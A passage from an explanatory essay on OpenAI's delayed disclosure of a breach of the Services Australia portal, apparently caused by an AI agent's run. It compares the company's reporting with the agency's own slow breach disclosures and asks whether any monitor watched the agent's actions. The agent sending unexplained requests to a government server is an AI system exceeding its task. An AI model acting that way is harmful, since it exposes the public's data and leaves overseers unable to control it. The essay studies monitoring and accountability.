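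The delay in telling the government had different causes. OpenAI told Australians that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company also apologised for how it handled its response. By contrast, the field operator who saw the leaking tank at the Brazilian plant phoned in before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check. A written rule with a deadline and a phone number would have prevented most of the delay without requiring anyone's tacit skill.

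Slow disclosure is also common where no AI is involved. An audit covered 165 data breaches that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported 117 of them (71%) after 50 days or more. OpenAI took less time, about 29 days from documenting the breach to sending the email, though the two periods may not start at the same point.

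The public account leaves out several facts that would matter for the argument. Information Age's timeline mentions no monitor or alarm at OpenAI on the night of the breach, and nothing at Services Australia before the email arrived. If no monitor was reading the agent's actions, OpenAI needed to install one. If a monitor flagged the run and nobody followed it up, OpenAI had much the same problem as a control room with too many alarms. If someone at Services Australia saw strange requests in the server's records in June and had nobody to tell, an informal function was working after all, and the organisation around it failed.
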